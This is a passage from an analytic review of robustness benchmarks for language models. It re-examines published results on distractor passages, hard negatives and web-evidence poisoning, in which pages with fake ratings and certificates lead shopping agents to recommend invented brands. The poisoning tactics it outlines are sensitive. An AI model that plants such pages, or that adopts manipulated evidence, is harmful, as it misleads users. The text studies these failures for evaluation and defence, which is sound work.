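| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 20.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 40.5 |
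| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 80.6 |

The choice of mean matters even more for random documents. The distilled model's published drop of 64.2% becomes 25%.

One argument for the harmonic mean is that it penalises a model that fails completely at one task, and some users need every task to work. But either mean is hard to interpret when it combines trivia, mathematics, social bias and airline bookings. With the arithmetic mean, models still lose between a fifth and almost half of their original score.

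The text also misattributes one result. It cites two drops on BBQ, the bias test, as evidence that random distractors can cause misaligned behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 93.0% to 33.7%. However, the main table lists both lower scores under hard negatives, which a language model wrote to resemble each question's theme. Random text lowered the scores much less. Gemini scored 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chat histories, while DeepSeek scored 87.0% and 85.0%.

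Lee and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to train models by reinforcement learning with one reward for a correct answer and another for copying or paraphrasing the useful information from the prompt. The second reward, called RARE, is unrelated to Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. For the distilled model with hard negatives, the published improvement is 306%, but the arithmetic mean rose by 58%. Most of this rise came from the reward for correct answers alone, which raised the mean from 26.8 to 39.7. Adding RARE raised it to 42.4 but lowered the scores on all three retrieval datasets. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding RARE raised all three scores by about two points.

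### Clean accuracy and size as predictors

Lee and colleagues conclude that strong clean performance does not guarantee robustness. Their scores for the four best models support this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest clean mean of the four and the largest drop. But the three models with the lowest clean means lost the most. Across all seven models, those with higher clean means tended to have smaller drops, with a rank correlation of 0.71, just short of statistical significance.

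Other tests find a weaker relationship. In *DRNOISE*, MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same clean accuracy, but their adoption rates differed by 16 points. In *RAGStress*, Qwen3-32B had higher closed-book accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 but did far worse with false documents. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) measured the share of correct answers that stayed correct when misleading charts replaced accurate ones. This share had a correlation of −0.07 with clean accuracy, and even the best models failed about 40% of the tasks they had solved with accurate charts. That study concerns images, and each model's share is based on different tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about retrieved text.

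Training can also raise both accuracy and instability. In the invented-words experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on MMLU without added text, compared with 58.5% for the base version. But its worst-tail degradation was also higher, at 40.7% compared with 24.5% for the base version.

Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally lost less performance. The clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion, and the results at 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical. Models within one family are trained similarly enough for this to be a fair test of size.

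Newer training can matter more across model generations. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for product recommendations after adding pages that promoted invented brands. Some pages only made a false claim, while the most elaborate included fake ratings, certificates and user reports. The table shows how often five of the models recommended an invented brand after seeing one in their search results. In the columns marked "cautious", the prompt warned the model about manipulated pages.

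| Model | Simple claim, % | Fake evidence, % | Simple claim, cautious, % | Fake evidence, cautious, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1 | 64.5 | 26.6 | 48.1 |

Under the standard prompt, Qwen3.8-27B recommended invented brands about half as often as the older Qwen3.5-397B, which has nearly 15 times as many parameters. The prompt also changed the ranking. With the simple claims, Kimi K3 recommended invented brands more often than GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard prompt but much less often under the cautious one. These figures, which Bi and colleagues call fooled rates, are adoption rates and include only cases in which the model saw an invented brand. The percentages are consistent with about 60 such cases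 per cell, so each has a margin of error of about 12 points, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Here too, a model's usefulness without manipulated pages did not predict how well it resisted them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B shared the highest rating under the standard prompt, but recommended a brand promoted by simple claims in 33.3%, 53.1% and 59.7% of cases, respectively. These are the newest models compared in this section, and later models may behave differently.

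### Does longer reasoning help?

Lee and colleagues report that reasoning for longer makes models less accurate when the prompt contains hard negatives. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. The longer answers were less accurate on every dataset tested when the prompt contained hard negatives. Without hard negatives, the longer answers were more accurate on Musique and TauBench's retail tasks and less accurate on two other datasets.

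This comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the errors. The researchers did not set how long the reasoning was, and a model that has already gone wrong may write more before it stops. To measure the effect of reasoning, an experiment has to vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the question and passages the same.

Bi and colleagues compared two models with reasoning switched on and off. Under the standard prompt, reasoning lowered the rate of recommending invented brands from 47.8% to 38.1% in Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% in Qwen3.8-27B. The cautious prompt gave improvements of about 9 and 20 points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with invented words, GPT-5.4 was much more stable with a low level of reasoning than with none, but going from medium to high did not further reduce its worst-tail degradation.

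In retrieval, Tan and colleagues' *PRGB* also found a large gain from Qwen3's reasoning mode. Li and colleagues examined the multi-document questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with reasoning than without. In 38.4% of them, the model without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it missed the most relevant document. This analysis helps explain how reasoning can improve answers, but it leaves out the questions on which reasoning did worse.

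Pham and colleagues' results show no reliable gain or loss in accuracy from more reasoning. On their 111 questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 6.3% at low effort to 4.5% at high effort, but that is only a drop from seven correct answers to five. The larger o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high effort.

They also call DeepSeek-R1 highly vulnerable to noisy search results, because its accuracy on the 254 questions fell from 22.4% without search to 11.0% with it. Qwen3-235B, which they describe as a weaker reasoner that benefits from search, rose from 4.3% to 11.4%. The two models were about equally accurate with search results in the prompt, and differed in how many questions they could answer without them. GPT-5, which used ChatGPT's built-in search, rose from 37.8% to 63.8%, so the warning about noisy search results does not apply to reasoning models in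 general.

Reasoning does not seem to prevent some errors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models sources with impossible statistics. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B trusted these sources almost as much as ones with valid statistics, whether reasoning was on or off. *TRIO* (2026) replaced one or three of five retrieved passages with barely relevant ones and found that Search-R1, a system trained to reason and search, was more sensitive to this than other methods. However, Search-R1 differs from those methods in more than its reasoning, and the replacements may also have removed evidence.

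### Agents that use tools

Tools let a model check what it has read, but they can also expose it to more false information. Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. These agents did better than the models without tools on clean prompts, but worse in all three noisy settings. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too readily on tool outputs and carry early mistakes into later steps.

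Bi and colleagues found the opposite with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. In one condition, software ran a single search and gave the model the top pages, while in the other the model could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. Under both prompts tested, both models recommended invented brands less often when they searched for themselves, even on questions where they had seen manipulated pages in both conditions. But when searching for themselves, the models were not clearly better at recognising unreliable evidence, and their answers were often slightly less useful.

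NoisyBench puts noise in the prompt from the start, whereas the shopping agents could leave a manipulated page unopened or look for another source. The tasks and models also differ, so the results do not contradict each other.

Agents benefit from search only if they keep searching. In *DRNOISE*, adding the false document reduced GPT-5.4's average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. The agent found some true evidence for every task, but gathered a complete chain of records for only 16 of the 100, compared with 45 in the clean condition. With all the original records and the false document in the prompt, the model answered 91 tasks correctly, compared with 12 when it had to search for the records.

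A general instruction to verify the evidence raised that score from 12 to 28. A more specific instruction, to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised it to 67, but the researchers wrote this instruction knowing what form the false documents took. They also tried the same model in another agent program, MiroFlow. Noise reduced accuracy from 70% to 22% in MiroFlow and from 81.7% to 15.7% in the original program. MiroFlow ran only once and under a different search budget, so its smaller drop and higher noisy score may not come from the agent's design.
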